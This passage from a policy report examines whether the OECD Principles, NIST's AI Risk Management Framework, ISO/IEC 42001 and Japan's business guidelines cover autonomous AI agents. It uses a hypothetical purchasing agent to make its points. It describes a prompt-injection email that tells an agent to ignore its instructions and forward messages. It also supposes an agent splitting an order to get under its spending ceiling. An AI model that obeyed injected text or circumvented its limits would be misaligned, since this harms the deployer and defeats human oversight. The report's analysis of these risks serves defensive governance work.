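# Do general voluntary AI guidelines cover autonomous agents that plan and act?

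## AI agents, voluntary guidelines and three tests of coverage

An AI agent is software in which an AI model pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out through tools and reading the result. A chatbot can draft an email for a person to send, while an agent with access to the mail account can send the email, read the reply and act on it. Companies already use agents to write and run code, manage files and submit expense claims, often with nobody approving each step.

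Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have published many guidelines on using AI responsibly, and much of this advice is voluntary, meaning that no law requires organisations to follow it. Most of the guidelines were written for AI systems in general, and their drafters mostly had in mind a system that produces a prediction or text for somebody to use. Such guidelines can formally apply to agents and still contain nothing useful about them, which makes it hard to say whether they cover agents.

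### How an agent works

A hypothetical wholesaler uses an agent to buy stock. The agent reads emails from suppliers, checks the firm's inventory and places orders of up to $5,000 each. It does this by calling tools, which are functions outside the model, such as web search, email or a database. It places 40 orders a day at about 25 tool calls per order, or about 1,000 actions a day.

Suppose a manager gives an agent the goal of keeping at least 200 boxes of printer paper in the warehouse at the best available price. Software surrounding the model assembles a text containing the goal, the firm's instructions, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model reads this text and proposes an action, such as checking the current stock of paper. The proposal is only text, so the surrounding software interprets it, checks whether the agent is allowed to take that action,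 and runs the query on the inventory system. The software adds the answer, 60 boxes, to the record and sends the updated record back to the model, which then proposes opening the latest email from a supplier. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished, the software reaches a limit on the number of steps, or a person intervenes.

Strands Agents' *Lesson 1*, a tutorial on building agents, explains that a model retains nothing after it answers a request. Any continuity between these rounds comes from the software that feeds the record back in.

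Ordinary purchasing software also places orders without a person, but it follows a script, such as reordering from the usual supplier when stock falls below a set number. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and tool use instead of following such a script. The wholesaler's agent might ask for a discount, or switch to a supplier it has never used, although no programmer wrote either step. Liu (2026), in the United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, explains that the programmer of a scripted workflow specifies the sequence of steps, while the programmer of an agent specifies only the conditions under which the model may choose its own steps.

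Several organisations may have a hand in those conditions.

| Part | What it does for the purchasing agent | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the record and proposes the next action | The developer of the model |
| Surrounding software | Runs the loop, carries out proposals, keeps the log | The developer of the agent, sometimes the wholesaler itself |
| Tools | Connect the agent to email, inventory and ordering | The wholesaler chooses them; outside firms often build them |
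| Permissions | Reject orders above $5,000, block changes to payment details | The wholesaler, within the options that the software offers |
| Memory | Stores past orders and notes on suppliers | The agent's developer designs it; the wholesaler decides what to keep |

The wholesaler is the deployer here, the organisation that puts the agent to work and grants its permissions. Engineers call the surrounding software the harness, though they define it differently. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the tools as part of it, while the company's piece on trustworthy agents lists them separately.

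A permission is a limit that the software enforces, while an instruction is text that the model may not follow. If the $5,000 ceiling is only a sentence in the agent's prompt, the model will probably follow it most of the time, but an ordering system that rejects anything above $5,000 will block every larger order. Even with that block, forty orders a day at the limit would total $200,000, and the agent could split a $9,000 purchase into two orders that are each under the ceiling.

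Judging by the evidence Liu collects, an agent's behaviour depends quite a lot on these outer parts. In one early demonstration, placing OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in a loop that let it revise its work raised its score on a coding test from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than the stronger GPT-4 scored in a single attempt. Both models are old now, but the harness also affects results on WildClawBench, a more recent benchmark that varies the harness while keeping the tasks the same. A deployer can therefore change what a system can do without changing the model. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) describe a firm that takes somebody else's freely available model, wraps it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The model's developer may never learn that this agent exists.

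Small error rates also compound over long chains of actions. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a chain of 500 steps less than 1% of the time, as Liu calculates. On the same assumptions, the purchasing agent, at 25 calls an order, would complete about 78% of its orders without a mistake, leaving roughly nine orders a day with errors. The actual number is probably lower, since agents detect and correct some of their own errors. Still, someone who tested the model one answer at a time would find it right 99% of the time and might reasonably approve it.

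Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent has to process. Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to the attacker. The wholesaler's agent reads email from outsiders, so someone posing as a supplier could try to redirect a delivery this way. Anthropic trains its models to recognise these attacks, monitors traffic for them and has outside testers attack its systems. It acknowledges that these measures together do not guarantee protection, and urges customers to think carefully about which tools, data and permissions they give an agent. A good part of the protection therefore depends on the deployer, who may know much less about the risk than the developer does.

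Policy writers often call such systems "agentic AI", but they disagree about which systems qualify. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) applies the term to several coordinated agents, while Osmond and Jego argue that one model with tools and a loop is enough.

### Kinds of voluntary guideline

Voluntary guidelines differ in how demanding they are and in whether an outsider could check compliance. Principles are the most abstract. The best known, from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, set out aims such as transparency and accountability without prescribing how to reach them. Risk frameworks instead describe a process. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers how an organisation identifies, measures and manages the risks of its AI systems, but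 the organisation decides which risks it will accept.

A certifiable standard turns the process into requirements that an auditor can check. The main example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company that passes the audit can show its certificate to customers. Governments, including those of Japan, Australia and Singapore, also publish guidance for firms, which is usually more practical in tone and closer to national law.

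Developers' pledges are promises that AI companies make about their own conduct. In autumn 2026 the White House and several leading companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes it as a path to self-regulation, while *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) criticises it for letting the companies define their own oversight.

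### How a voluntary text gains legal weight

A contract can make a voluntary guideline binding on the parties. If the wholesaler's agreement with its software supplier requires the supplier to follow the NIST framework, the supplier breaches the contract if it ignores the framework. Public bodies can refuse bids from companies that lack a certificate or cannot document their controls, which leaves companies that want the business little choice but to comply.

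Negligence claims work less directly. Suppose the agent sends a small supplier several mistaken orders, and the supplier loses money making goods that nobody wants. If the supplier sues, it has to show that the wholesaler failed to take reasonable care, and it may cite published guidance as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. A court can weigh that evidence without treating it as decisive. Guidance that recommends a spending limit and a way to cancel orders would help the supplier much more than guidance that recommends accountability.

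Finally, a legislature can reward compliance. Texas does so in the *Artificial Intelligence Protection* chapter of the Texas Business and Commerce Code (2025), in force since 1 January 2026. The chapter prohibits certain uses of AI, with penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure. However, a company is not liable if it discovers the violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the general framework, or with another recognised risk framework. Adopting a framework does not excuse a violation that somebody else uncovers by other means. A company that finds the violation through its own testing, though, has a defence even if it follows no framework.

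The Texas reward is therefore real but narrow. Many of the prohibitions concern deliberate conduct, such as developing or deploying a system with intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm, so an agent's mistaken order for 10,000 boxes of paper would violate none of them. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the chapter, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation, though licensing agencies may add their own sanctions. The statute does seem to cover agents, since the bill behind it, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), begins its definition of an AI system with "any machine-based system". But the defence depends on compliance with a recognised framework, even if that framework contains no advice on agents.

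States can also withdraw the legal weight they give to voluntary guidelines. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offered deployers more than Texas does, because they could demonstrate reasonable care by maintaining a risk programme consistent with the NIST framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The governor signed the repeal on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the Act was due to take effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement starts on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit delays it. It drops the duty of care, the required risk programme and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Firms that built programmes around the NIST framework to comply with the original Act therefore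 no longer gain a defence in Colorado by keeping them.

WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check them against their legal obligations and what they are telling Congress and regulators. Investigators can compare a public promise with the company's conduct.

### Three tests

Saying that a guideline "covers" agents could mean any of three things, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

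A guideline passes the scope test if its definitions include AI agents, and they usually do. The OECD's definition of an AI system includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", and an order for paper is such an output. Narrower texts can fail the test. The G7's guiding principles target "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems", and Osmond and Jego object that this measures the wrong thing. The definition covers a powerful model that only writes text but may exclude a small, older model with write access to a database. If the wholesaler's agent runs on the older model, the principles may not cover it, even though it can spend $200,000 a day.

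The substance test is whether the guideline's advice addresses what an agent does differently from other AI. For the purchasing agent, the advice would have to help someone decide which systems the agent may write to, which orders need a person's approval, what happens when a manager stops it halfway through an order, and what record remains. Liu recommends that institutions document much the same things, and observes that most existing state and intergovernmental instruments do not name the harness. The approval of a model or system may then extend to whatever permissions the firm grants, without anyone having decided that it should.

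Osmond and Jego go further and call the NIST framework structurally inadequate for agents. That seems too strong, since they compared definitions rather than studying firms that use the framework. A general duty to manage risk can lead a competent firm to set sensible permissions even if the framework never mentions them, and the drafters may well have left out such detail on purpose because it would date quickly. But a less competent firm can follow the same text faithfully and never consider permissions.

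A guideline passes the practice test if organisations are known to follow it for their agents. A signature shows that a company was willing to be associated with the guideline, and a company's own report shows what it chose to disclose. An audit is stronger evidence, provided that the auditor examined the agents and not only the policies of the department that runs them. Such evidence is scarce. Anthropic, which sells agents and has an incentive to present the industry as careful, acknowledges that companies use their own methods to test how well their agents resist prompt injection, and that nobody independently verifies the results.

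A guideline can pass one test and fail another. Detailed advice on agent permissions passes on scope and substance but fails in practice if no firm adopts it. A broad management standard might have thousands of certified users and still fail on substance. The wholesaler could renew such a certificate every year while the $5,000 limit on its agent's orders existed only as an instruction in the agent's prompt.

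## The OECD Principles, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 applied to an agent

Much other AI guidance borrows from three texts. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains the OECD Principles and a definition of an AI system that other drafters have often copied. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) adapts that definition and adds a process for managing risk. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the certifiable standard. All three apply to the wholesaler's purchasing agent, although their drafters mostly had other systems in mind. They are less useful to the manager who has to decide what the agent may do, and NIST spent much of 2026 producing more specific material.

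### The OECD definition, phrase by phrase

The OECD's governing council adopted the Recommendation in May 2019 and revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. An AI system is now "a machine-based system" that has "explicit or implicit objectives" and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, that can influence "physical or virtual environments". According to the definition, systems differ in their "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment".

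The purchasing agent is clearly machine-based, but "system" is the more important word because it covers the loop, tools and permissions around the model as well as the model itself. A definition aimed at models would leave most of that out. Where the system ends is less clear. If the agent bargains by email with a supplier's sales agent, the two could count as one system or two, and that affects which firm is accountable for the deal.

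The manager's instruction to keep 200 boxes of paper in stock is an explicit objective. The agent also works towards goals that nobody typed, such as finding a second supplier because the first is slow to reply. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", which fits such a goal poorly. Since the 2023 revision, objectives may be implicit, so a person need not have written them down.

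The agent also infers, since it works out each step from the record instead of following a script. The OECD's revision clarified that input may come from machines as well as people, which matters because most of what the agent reads is replies from other software. A script that reorders paper whenever stock falls below 200 boxes probably falls outside the definition, since its programmer has already worked out the output.

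The agent's outputs also fit the OECD definition, though slightly less clearly, because the definition's examples of outputs do not include actions and the model itself produces only text. The list of examples opens with "such as", however, and an order for paper is a decision on any ordinary reading. The order changes the supplier's order book, which is a virtual environment, and some days later the stock in the warehouse, which is a physical one. But the test of influencing an environment is easy to pass, since a chatbot that recommends a supplier to a manager can also do so through the manager. The definition therefore covers the agent but does not distinguish it from software that only gives advice.

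The sentence on autonomy does not distinguish them either. It describes how AI systems vary but sets no threshold, so a system with hardly any autonomy is still an AI system. None of the principles becomes stricter as autonomy rises. Some critics think "levels of autonomy" is the wrong idea altogether. Adaptiveness after deployment fits agents better than the drafters may have realised. The purchasing agent stores notes on suppliers, and a note that one of them is unreliable will change what it orders next month, although nobody has retrained the model.

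The agent therefore satisfies every phrase of the scope test. In a separate 2026 paper, the OECD returned to the question of what distinguishes an agent.

### The OECD principles that bear on an agent

The principles are addressed to "AI actors", which include organisations that deploy or operate AI. The wholesaler is therefore an AI actor, as are the developers of the model and the agent, and each should apply the principles according to its role. Governments that adhere to an OECD recommendation are expected to do their best to implement it, but firms cannot be certified for following it.

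Some of the principles suit the purchasing agent well. The transparency principle says that AI actors should make people aware when they are interacting with an AI system, which applies here because the agent writes to salespeople who may assume it is a person. AI actors should also provide information that lets those harmed by a system challenge its output. A small supplier that has made goods to fill a mistaken order would want that information.

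The provision on human oversight is vaguer. It calls for safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", including against misuse, which would cover a fraudster who hides instructions in an email. It doesn't specify how much oversight is enough. At one minute each, a person would need almost 17 hours to review the agent's 1,000 daily actions, but only 40 minutes to review its 40 orders. Reviewing the orders is clearly better, although it would miss an agent that had read the payroll files before making a sensible purchase. Someone who knows the firm's systems could decide what to review, but the principle's only guidance is that safeguards be "appropriate to the context".

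The most relevant provision is in the OECD principle on robustness, which since 2024 has called for mechanisms to ensure that systems which risk undue harm or behave in undesired ways "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". This is fairly simple for a system that scores loan applications, because it produces no more scores once somebody switches it off. It can be harder for an agent, which may be partway through a task when it is stopped.

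Suppose a manager sees that the agent has begun to order 10,000 boxes of paper. Halting the loop prevents the next action but does not recall orders already sent. If the agent has accepted a quotation but not yet recorded it in the inventory system, halting it leaves the firm with a purchase missing from its own records. Repair may mean deleting a false note from the agent's memory, since a restarted agent would otherwise read the note and repeat the mistake. Decommissioning means closing the program, revoking the agent's passwords and cancelling any standing orders. The word "safely" in the OECD's provision covers all of these steps in principle, but a firm would have to work out each one itself. The provision also helps only if somebody notices the undesired behaviour in time. The OECD's background note refers to override "by human interaction", but the principle does not specify who or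 what intervenes, so an automatic cut-off would also satisfy it.

Finally, under the accountability principle, AI actors should ensure the traceability of "datasets, processes and decisions" so that people can analyse the system's outputs and respond to inquiries. For an agent, this would have to mean logging every tool call and recording who granted which permission. AI actors should also manage risk continuously, in co-operation with suppliers and one another. That is sensible for a system whose model, software and tools come from different firms, but the principle does not specify how those firms should divide the work.

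### The NIST framework's four functions

NIST released its framework on 26 January 2023. It applies to any engineered or machine-based system that can generate outputs "influencing real or virtual environments", so it also applies to the purchasing agent. Its core is 72 short outcome statements, which NIST calls subcategories, under the headings Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A firm picks the ones that suit it, and NIST warns that they are not a checklist.

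The Govern function concerns the organisation. A diligent wholesaler would name a manager responsible for the agent, train the staff who work with it and decide how large a loss it could tolerate. It would also enter the agent in an inventory of its AI systems and plan for outages at the model's developer and for retiring the agent safely. A firm that took these steps would be better prepared than one that let each department set up its own agents.

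The difficulties start with the inventory. An employee can create an agent in an afternoon by connecting a model to a mailbox, and that agent can start others that run for only a few minutes. The framework does not indicate which of these agents the inventory should list. It also does not deal with authority. The wholesaler surely has rules on which employees may sign for $5,000, but someone must also decide who may grant that power to software, and under whose name the software then acts. If the agent logs in with the manager's password, the records will show that the manager placed every order. The Govern function includes policies on the roles of people and AI systems, and a careful firm could address the problem there, but only if it had already recognized the problem.

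Under Map, a firm works out the context and risks of a system, then makes an initial decision on whether to go ahead. The wholesaler would write down that the agent buys office supplies, from which suppliers and within what limits, and list what could go wrong, such as duplicate orders or a fraudulent change of delivery address. One subcategory covers defining the tasks the system will support and the methods it uses, with "classifiers, generative models, recommenders" as examples. Another covers how people may use and oversee the system's output. Both suit a system whose results go to a person.

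An agent chooses its own steps, so nobody can list them beforehand. If an agent has five tools and makes 25 calls per order, there are 5²⁵ possible sequences, or about 300 quadrillion, before counting what it writes in each call. The practical alternative is to map what the agent can reach. For each tool, the firm identifies the worst single use and the worst repeated use, then narrows the permissions until both are acceptable. A firm could record this analysis under the subcategory on risk controls for a system's components. Nothing in the framework suggests doing so, however, and a firm that mapped only the intended purpose could reasonably believe it had finished.

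NIST's advice on setting priorities is more worrying, because it could mislead. It suggests that systems may call for lower initial priority if they interact only with other computer systems and were trained without sensitive data than if they deal directly with people. On this reasoning, a version of the purchasing agent that orders through suppliers' software and never writes to a person would look like a low priority, although it could still spend $200,000 a day. NIST adds that such systems can have safety or social consequences downstream, and that firms should keep reassessing them. Even so, NIST treats contact with people as the main sign of risk here, while for an agent the main sign is often what it can change.

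NIST's Measure function calls for tests before deployment and regularly afterwards, under conditions similar to actual use, and for monitoring once the system is running. It also recommends involving assessors who did not build the system and documenting risks that the firm cannot measure. The wholesaler might set up a copy of its inventory system and some fictitious suppliers, let the agent place 200 orders and count how many are correct.

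This is a good test, and the phrase about similar conditions supports it. But the framework's account of accuracy relies on test sets and on rates of false positives and false negatives, which suit single outputs and miss errors that build up over a whole order. Checking only the finished orders would also miss an agent that splits a purchase to get under its ceiling, because the right paper still arrives at the right price, so somebody has to examine the sequence of actions as well as the result.

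The number of trials matters too. Even if all 200 trial orders succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%, by a statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. At 40 orders a day, that is up to three bad orders in a working week. The framework calls for measures of uncertainty but lets the firm set the acceptable level.

The NIST framework lists adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker designs to fool a model), poisoned training data and the theft of models or data as common security concerns. It doesn't mention prompt injection, though NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024 does. The framework describes protection mostly as keeping outsiders out of the AI system, and it gives no advice on permissions, which limit what the system itself can access. It does refer readers to NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework, which includes the principle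 of least privilege, under which a user or program should have only the access that its task requires. A security engineer would probably follow that reference and apply the principle to the agent, but a purchasing manager probably would not.

Manage covers what the firm does once it knows its risks, each of which it can reduce, pass to somebody else, avoid or accept. The wholesaler might cap total spending at $30,000 a day and insure against fraud. Another subcategory calls for mechanisms, with people assigned to them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. Manage also provides for responding to unforeseen risks and informing the people whom an incident affects. In practice, a named employee would know how to halt the agent, whom to call at the suppliers and what to check before restarting it. This is more concrete than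 the OECD's provision because it assigns the job to somebody, but the half-finished order is just as much of a problem under both.

Delegation to other agents is the largest gap. Suppose the purchasing agent asks a logistics company's agent to arrange delivery and gives it the warehouse's access code. The wholesaler can deactivate its own agent, but the logistics company's agent keeps running and still has the code. NIST's introduction mentions a system's "interactions with other AI systems" as one source of risk, yet none of the 72 subcategories covers them. The subcategories on third parties deal with suppliers of software, data and models. A firm would have to interpret them quite broadly to decide what one agent may give another, or who is liable when the second agent makes a mistake.

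### ISO/IEC 42001 and what an auditor would see

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. The organisation assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society. It then compares its safeguards with an annex of 38 controls and explains in writing which it applies and which it leaves out. An auditor checks that the organisation has done this and follows its own procedures.

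Several controls would help with the purchasing agent, including keeping event logs, monitoring systems in operation, using each system as intended, and dividing responsibilities between the firm, its suppliers and its customers. In the annex, "tooling" means the resources people use to build and run AI systems, not the functions an agent can call. No control deals specifically with limits on an agent's actions, with chains of actions or with delegation.

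One clear advantage of the standard over the NIST framework is that an outside auditor can check the limits a firm sets. If the wholesaler's written procedures require the ordering system to reject any order above $5,000, the auditor can ask to see a rejected order. If the firm never writes the limit down, the auditor has much less reason to look. The firm also defines which activities its management system covers, so a customer who sees the certificate needs to find out whether purchasing is among them.

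### Searching the texts for agents

Critics often complain that general guidelines never mention agents, and a text search confirms this for the OECD Recommendation and the NIST framework. The letters "agent" appear in the OECD Recommendation only inside a web link to a United Nations document, and the word "agent" does not appear in the prose of the NIST framework. Both texts use "agency", but to mean people's capacity to make their own choices.

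ISO/IEC 42001 takes its vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989:2022, which defines an AI agent as, roughly, an automated entity that responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. This definition is broad enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner. It has little practical effect, however, because the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 make no special provision for agents.

The timing explains a good deal.

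| Date | Guidelines | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD adopts its Recommendation | |
| January 2023 | NIST releases its framework | |
| March 2023 | | AutoGPT, an open-source program, runs GPT-4 in a loop with tools |
| November 2023 | OECD revises its definition | |
| December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001 | |
| May 2024 | OECD revises its principles | |
| July 2024 | NIST releases its Generative AI Profile | |
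| October 2024 | | Anthropic releases a trial version of a model that can operate a computer |
| January 2025 | | OpenAI releases Operator, an agent that uses a web browser |

NIST finished its framework two months before AutoGPT made agents built on language models widely known, and all three texts had their present wording before the large AI companies sold agents that could operate a computer. The timing is a better excuse for NIST than for the OECD, which revised its text twice after AutoGPT appeared. The OECD explained both revisions largely by reference to generative AI, which worried governments at the time. The idea of an agent was not new. The standard textbook on AI has treated the field as the study of agents since 1995, and NIST cites ISO/IEC 22989, which defines an agent, as one source for its own definition of an AI system. The drafters therefore had the concept available, though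 they could not have known how quickly companies would give agents access to email and money.

### Whether general texts should mention agents at all

Defenders of the guidelines can reply that the silence is deliberate. NIST set out to write a framework that would apply to any AI technology, and describes it as a catalogue of outcomes that users adapt to their own circumstances. The OECD wanted a standard flexible enough to last in a fast-moving field, and concluded in its 2024 review that the Recommendation remained fully relevant. Generality is also practical, because a text that needs wide agreement cannot be rewritten for every new product. Drafting the NIST framework took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations, according to the *AI Risk Management Framework* page at NIST's online resource centre.

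NIST also planned for detail to be added later through profiles, which apply the framework to a particular sector, technology or use. The 2023 text gives hiring and the use of large language models as possible subjects, and the Generative AI Profile is one result. Because NIST planned for such additions, more specific guidance on agents would not mean the framework had failed.

Most of this reply seems right. A knowledgeable reader could fill three of the four gaps in the NIST framework from its text. The reference to the Cybersecurity Framework points to permissions, the call for realistic test conditions points to trials of whole orders, and the instruction to keep mapping as capabilities change points to regular reviews of what the agent can reach. The framework offers almost no guidance on the fourth gap, delegation between agents. Osmond and Jego's charge that the framework is structurally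 inadequate for agents therefore still seems too strong.

The reply is much weaker for firms without a knowledgeable reader. NIST acknowledges that small and medium-sized organisations may face different challenges in using the framework, depending on their capabilities and resources, and these firms can now buy an agent as easily as a large bank can. One of them could work through all 72 subcategories without setting any permissions for its agent, and still argue in Texas that it had substantially complied with a recognised framework. It is reasonable for a document to be general if experts will interpret it, but attaching legal benefits to it is risky when non-experts rely on it.

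The NIST framework contains no evidence that using it makes AI systems safer. In 2023 NIST left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work and encouraged users to assess for themselves whether it had helped. Firms can at least be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, though the certificate may not cover their agents.

### What NIST has added since

NIST began to work on agents specifically in 2025, and by December 2026 it had published a good deal, most of it preliminary.

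| Work | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security overlays for AI systems, including agents | Proposed August 2025 | Unclear whether the agent overlays are complete |
| Request for information on agent security | January 2026 | Closed on 9 March |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 2026 | Launched as a continuing programme |
| Concept paper on agent identity and authorization | Early 2026 | Comments closed on 2 April; NIST staff have since published blog posts |
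| Key practices for incidents involving agents | October 2026 | Published as version 1.0 |
| Draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems | November 2026 | Open for comment until 18 December |
| Revision of the AI Risk Management Framework | No date announced | In progress |

The request for information came from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) reported that the center asked how organisations measure and improve the security of agents when building and deploying them. That is close to what the 2023 framework leaves out, and the request suggests that NIST did not consider the existing guidance sufficient.

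In February the center launched a broader programme. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes work to support industry-led technical standards, remove obstacles to common protocols for communication between agents, and study agent identity and security. The language is partly promotional, with references to American dominance at the technological frontier, and part of the purpose is to encourage adoption. The programme is due to produce voluntary guidelines among its outputs, but the launch page contained none that a deployer could follow. It invited people to comment on the identity paper and register for listening sessions on particular sectors.

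Agent identity means being able to tell which agent is acting, on whose behalf and with what authority. If the purchasing agent has its own identity instead of borrowing the manager's password, the supplier can check that an order really comes from the wholesaler's agent. The wholesaler can revoke the agent's access without locking the manager out, and can tell from its log which of them did what. Identity would also make delegation easier to manage, since the logistics company's agent could receive a pass that opens one warehouse door for one afternoon. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), an August post on NIST's blog, argues for giving agentic AI a strong identity foundation. The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. Blog posts can guide engineers, but a firm cannot certify itself against them or easily write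 them into a contract.

The overlays would be easier to use in that way. An overlay selects controls from NIST's catalogue of security controls and adapts them to one kind of system. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI, including one for single agents and another for systems of several agents. The multi-agent overlay would address the gap on delegation most directly. Because an overlay consists of specific controls, such as restricting an account's access, an auditor could check it far more easily than a general outcome.

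NIST's most specific advice on agents so far came in October 2026, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA. The document defines an agent as a system that can interact with an environment, receive information and autonomously carry out actions towards a specified goal. The definition includes the software around the model and any sub-agents. The document uses the term "SI agent", which means much the same as "AI agent", because an executive order by President Trump renames AI "super intelligence" in government. Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, describes this change from inside NASA.

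The practices cover much of what the 2023 framework omits. Under them, organisations should limit an agent's access to what its task requires, restrict communication between agents to intended channels, and allow network connections only to approved destinations where possible. They should be able to block or terminate an agent's activity quickly, and should design their security on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in it. That assumption is a change from the 2023 framework, which mostly treats an AI system as something that may perform badly or come under attack, rather than something that may work around the controls.

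The document also defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies. If the purchasing agent splits a $9,000 order to get under its ceiling, that might well count, since the document lists unauthorised financial transactions as an example. If a fraudster's email tricks the agent into redirecting a delivery, that does not count, because the document treats actions that result from prompt injection as instructed. This helps investigators distinguish a misbehaving agent from one that an attacker has deceived. The wholesaler would still need procedures for both, because its loss is the same either way.

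The main limitation is the intended audience. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and added only that the practices may also apply to those that deploy them. Most of the technical advice would suit the wholesaler, but the manager would have to find it in a document about super intelligence and recognise that it also applied to buying paper.

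NIST continued this work in November. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agentic ones, and ways to reduce the damage. A week earlier it had announced a report on a May workshop where more than 400 people from government, industry and academia discussed how to handle AI incidents. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), future work includes better monitoring and evidence collection, and a clearer division of responsibilities between model developers, deployers and users. The wholesaler's position is weakest on this division of responsibilities, since it grants the agent's permissions but depends on other firms for the model and much of the software.

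NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* states that version 1.0 of the general framework "is being revised", but does not give a date or indicate whether the new version will mention agents. The page lists the Generative AI Profile and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, but no profile for agents. Until NIST publishes a revision or an agent profile, a firm that wants to use the framework for an agent has to combine the 2023 text with the newer documents itself.

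## Japan and Australia: adding agents to existing guidance

NIST has so far published its advice on agents separately from its general framework, while Japan added agents to its general guidelines for business. Australia's approach is closer to NIST's. It kept general guidance for firms, while its federal government and the state of New South Wales issued separate texts on agents for the public sector. This choice affects who finds the advice, because the wholesaler's manager will probably read one general document and may never open a separate one on agents.

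### The status of Japan's guidelines

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) first published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, merging three older documents. They issued version 1.1 in March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. The official English text of *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (MIC and METI, 2026) is a provisional translation, and the ministries refer readers to the Japanese original for accuracy. They call the guidelines a "living document" and have revised them every year, while NIST is still working on the first revision of its 2023 framework.

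The guidelines are not binding. Japan also has an AI Act, in full force since September 2025, but only one of its 28 articles is in substance addressed to companies, and it contains no penalties, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a law firm's newsletter on Japanese AI law. In practice, the guidelines cover much of what the Act does not.

Kitahama Partners' *The “AI Guidelines for Business (Ver1.2)” for fiscal year 2025 were published* (2026), a client note from another law firm, describes the guidelines as increasingly a de facto standard. It warns that a company may be liable for an accident if it neglected to analyse its agent's risks, or recognised a serious risk and still did not require a person to make the decision. Japanese courts have decided very few cases of this kind. Lawyers have not settled whether a contract that an agent makes without authorisation binds the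 company using it, so if the wholesaler were Japanese, its lawyer could not say with confidence whether it had to pay for 10,000 unwanted boxes of paper.

Version 1.1 already mentioned agents, but as a likely source of efficiency and productivity, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025). A year later the ministries were more concerned about the risks. In *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), a set of slides on the update, MIC and METI cite the spread of agents and robots as a reason to specify which risks each kind of business should address. They are also concerned about the guidelines' growing length, because local governments and small firms that are new to the subject need to be able to use them.

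### What the main part of Japan's guidelines covers

According to MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2”* (2026), the main part of the guidelines covers why firms should manage AI and what they should aim for, and the appendix covers how to do it. In English, the main part is 41 pages long and the appendix more than 160.

The main part now defines an AI agent as an AI system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal". The purchasing agent qualifies because it reads emails and stock levels and places orders. For reference, MIC and METI also print the ISO/IEC 22989 definition, in which an agent pursues "its own goals". Someone could argue that software doesn't meet that definition if a manager told it to keep 200 boxes in stock. The slightly different Japanese wording avoids this dispute because it covers an agent no matter whose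 goal it pursues.

The Japanese definition also sets no minimum level of autonomy. A footnote includes "systems with a certain degree of autonomy", so the purchasing agent would still be an agent if a manager had to approve its larger orders. The drawback is that the definition is very broad. A spam filter that learns which messages are junk and moves them to a folder arguably perceives its environment, acts on its own and has a goal. A fixed reordering script probably falls outside the definition, because the guidelines define an AI system as containing software with a learning function. This breadth does little harm in voluntary guidelines, because at worst someone reads advice they did not need.

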